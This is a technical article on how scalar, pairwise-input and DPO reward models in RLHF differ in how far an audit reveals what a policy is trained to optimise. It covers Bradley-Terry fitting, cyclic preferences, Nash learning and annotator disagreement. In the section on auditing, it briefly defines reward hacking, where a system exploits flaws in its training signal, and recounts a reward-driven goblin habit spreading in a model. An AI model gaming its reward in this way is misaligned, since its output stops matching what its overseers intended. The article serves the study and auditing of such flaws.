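# Pairwise and scalar reward models in RLHF: how far each reveals what a policy is trained to optimise

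## The training designs compared, and what it means to inspect one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from qualitative feedback, such as a choice between two behaviours. Early applications included simulated robots and Atari games. RLHF is now best known as a stage in training large language models, where it helps turn a system that continues text into one that answers requests.

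People cannot judge every response a language model writes during training, so a learned signal takes their place. The signal may be a number for each response, a comparison of two responses, or a quantity computed from the trained language model itself. These forms differ in how easily a person can inspect them, and may also differ in how much an inspection reveals about the behaviour that training will produce.

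### From comparisons to a trained policy

Much later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. In the last stage, which used no new human labels, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

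The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the rankings to the numbers. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ gives, for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

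$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two scores is thus the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over a dataset $D$ of comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected:

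$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the example answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

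The language model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. If it chased the score without restraint, it could drift into strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective as

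$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of distance. This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution:

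$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. The exponential matters to anyone who wants to read a reward. Suppose two responses score 0.8 apart, which under Bradley–Terry means that about 69% of people prefer the better one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse by $e^{8}$, or roughly 3,000. A mild majority in the data can become near-certainty in the policy, and the score alone does not reveal it; one needs $\beta$ and the reference policy as well.

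PPO only approaches this optimum, and developers may add other terms to the objective. The standard version of InstructGPT was also trained to assign high probability to pretraining text, because the team had seen performance fall on public language benchmarks. The *optimisation target*, meaning what the training signal rewards, can therefore include more than the reward model's score.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

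The usual scalar reward model is trained on pairs of responses, so a reward model can be both pairwise and scalar. The literature also uses "pairwise reward model" for two different things. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early-2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, uses the term when describing the loss of a network that scores responses one at a time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses it for a function that takes two responses together and returns the better one.

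*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) separates the format of the reward (a number, a written critique, or something implicit) from the scoring pattern, which is pointwise if the model scores one response at a time and pairwise if it compares two. *PaTaRM* (2025) distinguishes how a model learns from how it operates after training. The type of label also varies independently of the loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists methods that deliberately convert numerical ratings into preference pairs, then train with a Bradley–Terry loss.

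The input to the finished model matters most for inspection. A network that takes one response at a time scores each response separately, whatever form the training data took, while one that takes two responses together outputs a comparison between them. Below, *pairwise-input preference model* refers only to the second kind.

### Four designs applied to one prompt

| Design | Label for training | What goes into the finished model | What comes out | What remains to inspect |
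|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head trained on comparisons | Which of two responses is better | A prompt and one response | One number, with no fixed zero | The network and its reward head |
| Scalar head trained on ratings | A grade for each response | A prompt and one response | One or more numbers on the rating scale | The network and a head with one output per graded quality |
| Pairwise-input preference model | Which of two responses is better | A prompt and two responses | The probability that the first is better | The comparing network, plus the rival policy it judges against |
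| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Which of two responses is better | A prompt and one response, through two language models | A scaled log-ratio of probabilities | The trained policy and the reference policy |

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A answers in one sentence. Response B gives the same time but opens by praising the question and closes with a paragraph on the history of egg timers. Two of three annotators prefer A.

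**A scalar head trained on comparisons** scores each response separately. A language model turns the prompt and response into a long vector, its final hidden state, and a single linear layer, the *reward head*, reduces that vector to one score. If A receives 1.3 and B receives 0.5, the gap of 0.8 implies that 69% of annotators would choose A, close to the two in three who did. The score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself, and one can't safely compare it with a score for a question about tax, because the loss never compared responses to different prompts. One can examine the complete network, which ends in one known direction, and whatever it computes about a response can affect the score only through that last projection.

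The meaning of the score gap also depends on the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that subtracts a margin of one, two or three from the gap, depending on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. A network trained this way has the same architecture and often produces the same ranking, but a gap of 0.8 is no longer the log-odds of a preference. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 used such a margin and that Llama 3 dropped it.

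**A scalar head trained on ratings**, or regression reward model, looks identical from outside but is trained differently. Annotators grade each response on a fixed scale, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's output and the grade. Wang and colleagues built one version with five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and another for helpfulness alone. Suppose the annotators give both egg answers a 3 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model returns 3.1 for A and 2.9 for B. These scores are on the annotators' scale, so 3.1 means "about a 3" on any prompt, though it does not translate into a share of people who would prefer A.

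The tie in the example is realistic. Wang and colleagues had annotators both grade and compare the same responses. Differences in grade correlated strongly with strength of preference (0.90), but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades. A coarse scale has readable units, but it loses distinctions that people make readily when they see two answers side by side.

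**A pairwise-input preference model** takes the prompt, A and B together. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines the model's output as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. For the egg question, it might return 0.69. The model is trained directly on the annotators' choices with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. This design does not assume that each response has a single underlying score, so the model can also represent circular preferences.

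Munos and colleagues assume that reversing the order of two responses gives the complementary probability, so if A beats B with probability 0.69, B beats A with probability 0.31. A network that reads the two texts in sequence is not guaranteed to satisfy this. Human annotators preferred the second response slightly more often than the first in the HelpSteer2 comparisons (41.6% against 36.5%), and Wang and colleagues cite far larger order effects, between 25% and 75%, for language models acting as judges. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns image generation, points out that a verdict that flips with the order can give the policy contradictory rewards for the same pair. Inspecting such a model therefore requires testing both orders.

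When Munos and colleagues train a policy, the preference model alone does not determine the reward for writing answer A. They draw one response from the policy and another from a rival policy, which in one version is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. The reward is the probability that the first response wins. Answer A gets 0.69 when the rival produces B, but may get 0.4 against an even crisper answer. If the rival policy is fixed, each response has a single average probability of winning, but that average changes when the rival does.

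Scalar models also remain common because they need less computation. *RewardAnything* (2025) counts 45 comparisons to rank ten responses with a pairwise model, but only ten scores with a scalar one. The InstructGPT team used the same saving during training. Nine responses yield 36 comparisons, but a scalar network processes only nine texts to compute the loss for all of them.

**DPO** does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective and solved it for the reward:

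$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to one prompt, the term cancels, and one can train the policy on the comparisons directly. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with a quantity $\hat r_\theta$ computed from the policy in the place of the reward model's score:

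$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The *implicit reward* is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Suppose the log-probability of A is −20 under the reference policy and −17 under the trained policy, while that of B, which is longer, goes from −40 to −45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.5, so the gap is again 0.8. The gap would also be 0.8 if A had fallen from −20 to −21 and B from −40 to −49, so a policy can fit the comparison well and still become less likely to write A.

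Computing the reward after DPO training requires two language models, the trained policy and the reference model it started from. Lambert complained in a 2024 post about having to keep track of the starting model when scoring with a DPO model. Any policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective if the reward is that policy's log-ratio against the reference. The implicit reward therefore describes exactly how the policy's probabilities have changed, but does not explain why the training data led to that change.

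### Preference, signal and policy

All four designs start from annotators' preferences. Training turns these preferences into a signal, which is then used to train a policy. Each step can lose information about the preferences or add something that was not in them.

Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The team stated that its procedure aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its contractors and researchers, rather than with human values at large. Developers then choose which judgements to keep. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators diverged most, and dropped the 22% of samples whose averaged preference was zero. These steps make the training data cleaner but hide disagreement from the model.

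The signal fits the surviving judgements imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on new choices by contractors who had supplied training data and 69.6% on the group left out. People agree with one another at a similar rate, so there is little room for a much better score. Accuracy also cannot show whether a model scores responses on the same grounds as people. In the egg example, a network that had learned to prefer shorter answers would rank A above B, and so would one that had learned to penalise flattery.

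OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage playful language in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When it compared outputs to the same problem with and without the creature words, the reward favoured those with the words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instruction, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI suspects that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. The company does not specify whether the reward came from a scalar or a pairwise model, so the case cannot settle which is easier to audit. It does show that a simple audit can find an unwanted preference in a reward,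 though finding it may not reveal how far the behaviour will spread.

### Why audit a reward model, and by what tests

The wider worry behind such audits is *reward hacking*, in which a system gains reward through flaws in the signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. If the flaw is visible in the reward model, developers can in principle fix it before they train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues say one benefit of a separate reward model is that it can be evaluated in isolation. Lambert argues this more forcefully in a 2024 post: a reward model needs no prompting and returns a score immediately, so an auditor can write two texts that differ in, say, political viewpoint and see which scores higher. The same check takes far more work with a model that generates text.

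The post also illustrates how someone can see a reward model's scores without knowing the reason for them. Lambert fed a sentence word by word to a publicly available reward model, which scored the fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" at 2.38 and the finished question at only 1.30. Developers train these models on complete responses, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The word "interpretable" is too imprecise here. *PaTaRM* says that scalar reward models often lack interpretability, and Wu lists this as a limitation of scalar rewards, while Lambert values the same models because they are so easy to query. They are describing different properties, which three tests can distinguish.

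*Readability* is whether a person can tell what the signal favours and by how much. A score gap of 0.8 between the egg answers is readable if the reader knows that the model was trained with a plain Bradley–Terry loss. A pairwise-input model gives a readable probability for this pair, but a reader who wants to know how A compares with all other answers must run many comparisons and choose which answers to include.

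*Attribution* means tracing the preference to its causes. A cause may be a feature of the text, such as B's flattery, a pattern in the training labels, or an identifiable computation inside the network. Evidence of attribution requires changing something and observing the effect on the score. An auditor might delete only the flattery from B, or alter the network's internal activity. If a model judges in words, its written explanation would count as evidence only if the stated reasons actually determine the verdict.

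*Prediction* means that an auditor's findings about the signal correctly predict how the trained policy behaves. If the audit finds that longer answers score lower, the test is whether a policy trained on that signal writes shorter answers, including on prompts unlike those in the audit. The result also depends on the penalty $\beta$, the reference policy, the training algorithm and the range of prompts, none of which is part of the reward model. DPO passes trivially because its implicit reward restates the policy. A harder test for DPO is whether someone could have predicted the policy's behaviour from the preference data before training began.

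## What the mathematics says a score or a comparison can express

Comparisons do not fully determine a score, and some patterns of preference do not fit any score. A preference model that takes two responses as input can represent those patterns, but there may then be no single ranking of the responses to inspect.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the zero point of a score, which can differ from one prompt to the next. If $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, then $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit comparisons between responses to the same prompt equally well, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. Both rewards also lead to the same policy. In the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels this factor.

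Suppose an answer about eggs scores 1.3 and an answer about tax scores 0.4. Adding 2 to every tax score would fit the data just as well and reverse their order. A developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score, whatever the prompt, therefore relies on differences between prompts that the comparisons don't establish. The InstructGPT team's shift doesn't establish them either, because it adds the same constant to every score rather than a separate one for each prompt. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to each prompt would make scores comparable across prompts if the reference answers were all equally good. Absolute ratings would also make them comparable, provided that annotators mean the same thing by a 3 for a tax answer as by a 3 for an egg answer.

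Doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, so a plain Bradley–Terry loss determines the size of the score gaps within a prompt, as long as the comparisons link the responses together. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, adding a constant to the scores of A and B leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the gap between A and C.

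In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) defined a measure of this linkage, which they call connectivity, and computed it on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear reward head on 10,000 pairs, using frozen hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested every head on the same prompts. The head trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset with many safety-related comparisons, had an average score gap of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. The head trained on SHP had a narrower average gap of 8.8, but its training data had more than four times the connectivity to the test prompts, and its accuracy was 78.4%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model, not with people.

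### Choosing the most readable of the equivalent rewards

If many rewards lead to the same behaviour, an auditor may as well read the simplest. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn this idea into a procedure. One chooses a rule for when two rewards count as equivalent and a cost $J$ that is low for rewards that are easy to read, then searches for the cheapest equivalent reward:

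$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r).$$

The procedure only needs to query the original reward, so it works on any network.

Jenner and Gleave work with agents that collect a reward at every step, as they move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ by an action $a$. Their equivalence rule is potential shaping, which gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

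where $\gamma$, a number below one, discounts later rewards. Over an episode the added terms cancel one after another until only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Jenner and Gleave adjust $\Phi$ by gradient descent to minimise either the average size of the reward, which favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere, or the change from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones.

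In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square, Jenner and Gleave disguised the reward with various potentials, including a random one. Their simplification procedure recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on rewards learned from synthetic preference comparisons. In the grid, these still looked very noisy after simplification. In a standard control task, driving a car out of a valley, they became much simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise probably reflects real errors in what the network learned. Simplification therefore helps an auditor separate harmless complexity from mistakes.

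Jenner and Gleave tested no language models. If a reward model scores only finished responses, the part of the reward that can be changed freely is the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt. One simple choice would be to subtract the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so that a score of 0.8 would mean 0.8 above that average. Jenner and Gleave also warn that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies but can differ in how easy they are to optimise, so training could end differently under the original reward and its simplified version.

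### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Choosing among equivalent scores presupposes that some score fits. Pukdee and colleagues begin instead with the records themselves. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, let $n$ be the number of records in which $y$ won and $n'$ the number in which $y'$ won. The *conditional preference distribution* is the share of the contests between two responses that the first one won:

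$$\omega = \frac{n}{n+n'}.$$

This is what comparison data contain, whether or not anyone has a hidden score in mind. A score can represent $\omega$ exactly if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n'} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair that annotators compared. The score is then $\log h$. For three responses the condition amounts to simple addition: the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C.

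A score always fits the data if developers draw the winning response from one source and the losing response from another, independently for each prompt. The score then equals the log-ratio of the two sources' probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues warn that if someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, the two are not independent, and a Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data.

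Developers usually train the model anyway. To see what they get, take one pair of responses, let $w$ be the share of all comparisons spent on it, and write $q = \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ for the model's prediction. Adding up the records in which $y$ won and those in which $y'$ won, the pair contributes to the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-w\big[\omega \log q + (1-\omega)\log(1-q)\big] = w\big[H(\omega) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, q)\big].$$

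The left side is a cross-entropy, and a cross-entropy always splits into an entropy $H$ and a KL divergence. The entropy depends only on the data, so training can't reduce it. Summing over all pairs gives

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \sum_{x,\{y,y'\}} w\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, q\big).$$

Minimising the loss therefore finds the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. This is called a KL projection. It finds a score that fits exactly if one exists. Otherwise it returns the closest one, and nothing in that score shows that the fit is inexact.

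More data do not remove the error that arises when no score can reproduce a set of preferences. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no score could reproduce them, while keeping the nearest score the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average at the end, compared with 2.8 points for the unaltered preferences.

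### A fit that reverses the strength of preferences

Suppose annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, in equal numbers for each pair, and the observed log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. The preferences contain no cycle, since most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. But no set of scores fits exactly, because the log-odds for A over C would have to be the sum of the other two, which is 4. The best fit gives A, B and C the scores 1, 0 and −1.

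| Pair | Observed log-odds | Observed probability | Fitted score gap | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |

We can check the fit by adding up each response's wins, since the predicted and observed totals must be equal at the minimum of the loss. A's total is 0.88 + 0.73 = 1.61 in both cases. B's observed total is 0.12 + 0.88 = 1, and its predicted total is 0.27 + 0.73 = 1.

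Someone reading the scores would conclude that people's strongest preference is for A over C, when it is their weakest. An accuracy test would not expose the mistake, since the model scores the majority's favourite higher in all three pairs. But the error would affect the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A against C by $e^{20}$, whereas a score gap equal to the observed log-odds for that pair would multiply them by $e^{10}$.

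*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits a table of preferences into a linear part, which a score can express, and a cyclic part, which it can't. Here the linear part is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The cyclic part adds 1 to each of the first two and subtracts 1 from the third, which gives 2, 2 and 1. Preferences can thus have a large cyclic part and still be transitive. With three responses, the table has three independent entries, and a score can set only two of them independently. With ten responses, it can set only nine of 45.

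The fitted score also depends on which pairs the annotators saw. If they had compared only A with C and B with C, the scores would fit those comparisons perfectly but put B one point above A. The model would then predict that 73% of people prefer B to A, when 88% prefer A. Munos and colleagues raise this as a general objection to reward models, because a score is an implicit comparison with the responses in the training data. They argue that a pairwise-input model is "essentially" free of this dependence because it receives both responses. That holds with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, but a real network still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike those it was trained on.

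### Cycles and the choice of opponent

When preferences form a pure cycle, the scores carry no information about them. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and every pair again has the same number of comparisons. Each response wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 20% with the other, so all three have the same total number of wins and receive the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if annotators had chosen at random.

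DPO has the same problem because its implicit reward is also a score. At the optimum, it would leave the odds among the three responses unchanged from the reference policy. A pairwise-input model could return the correct value of 0.8 for each pair.

Training a policy, however, requires a reward for each response. A fixed opponent policy $\mu$ supplies one, the response's average chance of winning:

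$$u_\mu(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective applies to this scalar too. In the cycle, though, the ranking turns with the opponent.

| Opponent writes | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | C |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Always C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | B |
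| Each a third of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None stands out |

The comparing network is the same in every row. An auditor who knew it perfectly but did not know the opponent could not tell which response training would favour.

Win rate and average score can disagree even when a Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences perfectly, as Munos and colleagues point out. For example, suppose one policy's answers always score 0, while another's score 10 in 40% of cases and −5 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 1 against 0, but loses about 60% of the comparisons. The disagreement would vanish if a policy could always pick the best answer, but it matters when the KL penalty or the limits of the network prevent that.

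### Nash learning and what self-play optimises

Munos and colleagues avoid choosing an opponent by asking for a policy that holds up against all of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This can be treated as a game in which two players each pick a policy and the payoff is the win rate. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the pure cycle, the equilibrium policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always wrote A would lose four times in five to one that always wrote C.

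They argue that the equilibrium reflects the preferences of a divided population better than a reward does. Their example has three types of people in nearly equal numbers. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, and together these preferences form a cycle. When one type is slightly rarer, the reward-maximising policy always gives the same response, and a small change in the population makes it switch entirely to another. The equilibrium stays close to an even mixture of responses despite such changes.

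The KL penalty used in practical training weakens this contrast. If the rarer type makes up 32.3% of people and the others 33.8% each, the fitted scores are only about 0.01, 0 and −0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference policy, the reward-trained policy gives the responses roughly 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, which is also near an even mixture. A mixture also doesn't give each person the response they prefer, because its output varies from one draw to the next regardless of who is asking.

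To find the equilibrium, algorithms usually rely on self-play, in which the policy competes against itself or a version of itself. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to image generation, writes out the objective at step $s$. In the notation used here, the next policy tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_s}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big],$$

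where $\pi_s$ is the current policy and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Within a single step this is ordinary training on a scalar reward, but the reward changes as soon as the policy does. In the cycle, a policy that mostly writes B earns reward for moving to A, after which C pays best, and then B again. To damp this chase, the algorithm in *Towards General Preference Alignment* adds a second penalty for moving far from $\pi_s$. Munos and colleagues use their blended opponent for the same purpose, and they prove that the last policy in the sequence converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Their proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-policy convergence for a related algorithm.

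If self-play does settle, the result satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,P(y\,\succ\,\pi^*\mid x)/\tau}.$$

This is the standard solution of the KL-regularised objective, with the win rate against $\pi^*$ as the reward. So a scalar optimisation target exists at the end of training, but it depends on the finished policy, so one can't compute it from the preference model beforehand without solving the game.

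*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) computes an approximate equilibrium for a single prompt by drawing $N$ responses from the reference policy and querying a preference model on the pairs. The number of queries grows with $N^2$, so 64 responses require about 2,000 comparisons. An auditor could use the same calculation to estimate which responses self-play would favour, though only among those sampled.

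### A vector in place of a score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a design between a score and a full comparison, the General Preference Model. It reads one response at a time, as a scalar reward model does, but returns a vector of $2k$ numbers, called an embedding. With $k=1$, each response gets two coordinates, $(a,b)$, and the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ are

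$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the model's output. This property, called skew-symmetry, rules out the order effects of a network that processes both texts in sequence. With larger $k$, the model adds up $k$ such terms, each weighted by a separate component that takes only the prompt as input.

If every response has the same second coordinate, $b=1$, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Letting $b$ vary allows the formula to express log-odds that Bradley–Terry cannot. For the three responses with log-odds of 2, 2 and 1, the vectors $(2, 0.25)$ for A, $(0, 1)$ for B and $(-2, 0.25)$ for C reproduce all three numbers exactly. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, exactly reproduce the pure cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough coordinates can represent any skew-symmetric table of log-odds, and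 they report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences they constructed for the purpose.

Like a scalar model, the design runs the network only once per response, so comparing $K$ responses takes $K$ runs instead of one for every pair. It then combines the vectors by simple arithmetic.

The vectors' coordinates are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pairs of coordinates may correspond to qualities such as helpfulness or creativity, but the formula does not assign them to any. Rotating all the two-dimensional vectors by the same angle leaves every log-odds unchanged, so the individual coordinates have even less fixed meaning than a score, which can shift only by a constant for each prompt. A reader can trust the comparisons that the vectors produce, but to obtain a ranking from them in a cyclic case, the reader must choose an opponent, as with any other pairwise model.

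Models that can express intransitive preferences are also harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can express such preferences. When the log-likelihood is concave, a fitting procedure can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The Bradley–Terry model has this property when each response has its own free score. Losing concavity matters less for neural reward models, because a deep network's log-likelihood is not concave in its weights, whether it outputs a score or a comparison.

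Whether a pairwise model's extra structure is worth keeping depends on the audit. To test whether a scalar reward model favours flattery, an auditor can add flattery to a thousand responses and average the changes in score. With a pairwise model, the auditor can measure how the flattery changes the responses' win rate against the reference policy, which is their chance of beating a typical response from that policy. The win rate is itself a scalar, so it discards the extra structure. But the auditor chooses, and so knows, the policy used for comparison, whereas a Bradley–Terry score depends on the responses compared in its training data, and their source may be undocumented.

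### Annotators behind an average

Scalar and pairwise models share a further limit, because both learn from averages over people. Suppose half the annotators pick A over B. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) give three possible explanations. Everyone might be choosing at random, half might always prefer A and the other half always B, or everyone might consider the responses equal and pick one only because they had to. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous two-way choices determine the average preference. Unless the choices are unanimous, however, they don't determine how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people had no preference.

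Random noise calls for more labels, a lasting split may call for different responses for different users, and widespread indifference suggests a poor question. More anonymous labels can't tell these cases apart, but asking the same person twice can. If the population is evenly split into two firm camps, two different people disagree half the time and one person never disagrees with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two rates is exactly half their measure of lasting disagreement. An option to abstain reveals indifference. Their tests used only synthetic data, and they assume that a person's two answers are independent given that person's type, which might fail if people remember what they chose.

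Comparing more pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50. B is everyone's middle choice in the first population and A is in the second, so a sensible compromise would differ, but the pairwise data are identical. Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that, in general, pairwise preferences alone cannot identify a hidden mixture of annotator types, and that identification requires rankings of at least three responses.

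That requirement applies to data in which comparisons are not linked by annotator. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a broad class of estimation methods cannot recover the variance among annotators from anonymous labels, but that linking two labels from the same person is enough to estimate it. Knowing the variance is less informative than knowing the annotator types, but it would at least let an auditor check whether annotators disagree when the model predicts 50%.

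### How common cycles are

A group's preferences can be circular even when each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Munos and colleagues note that psychologists have long asked whether individuals also have circular preferences.

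*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each annotator's ranking is drawn at random, preference cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the theorem concerns whether at least one cycle exists, not what share of triples are cyclic. One version of the theorem also draws rankings from the Luce model, under which the population's pairwise preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a score could describe them without error. The cycles in that version come from taking majority votes in a limited panel.

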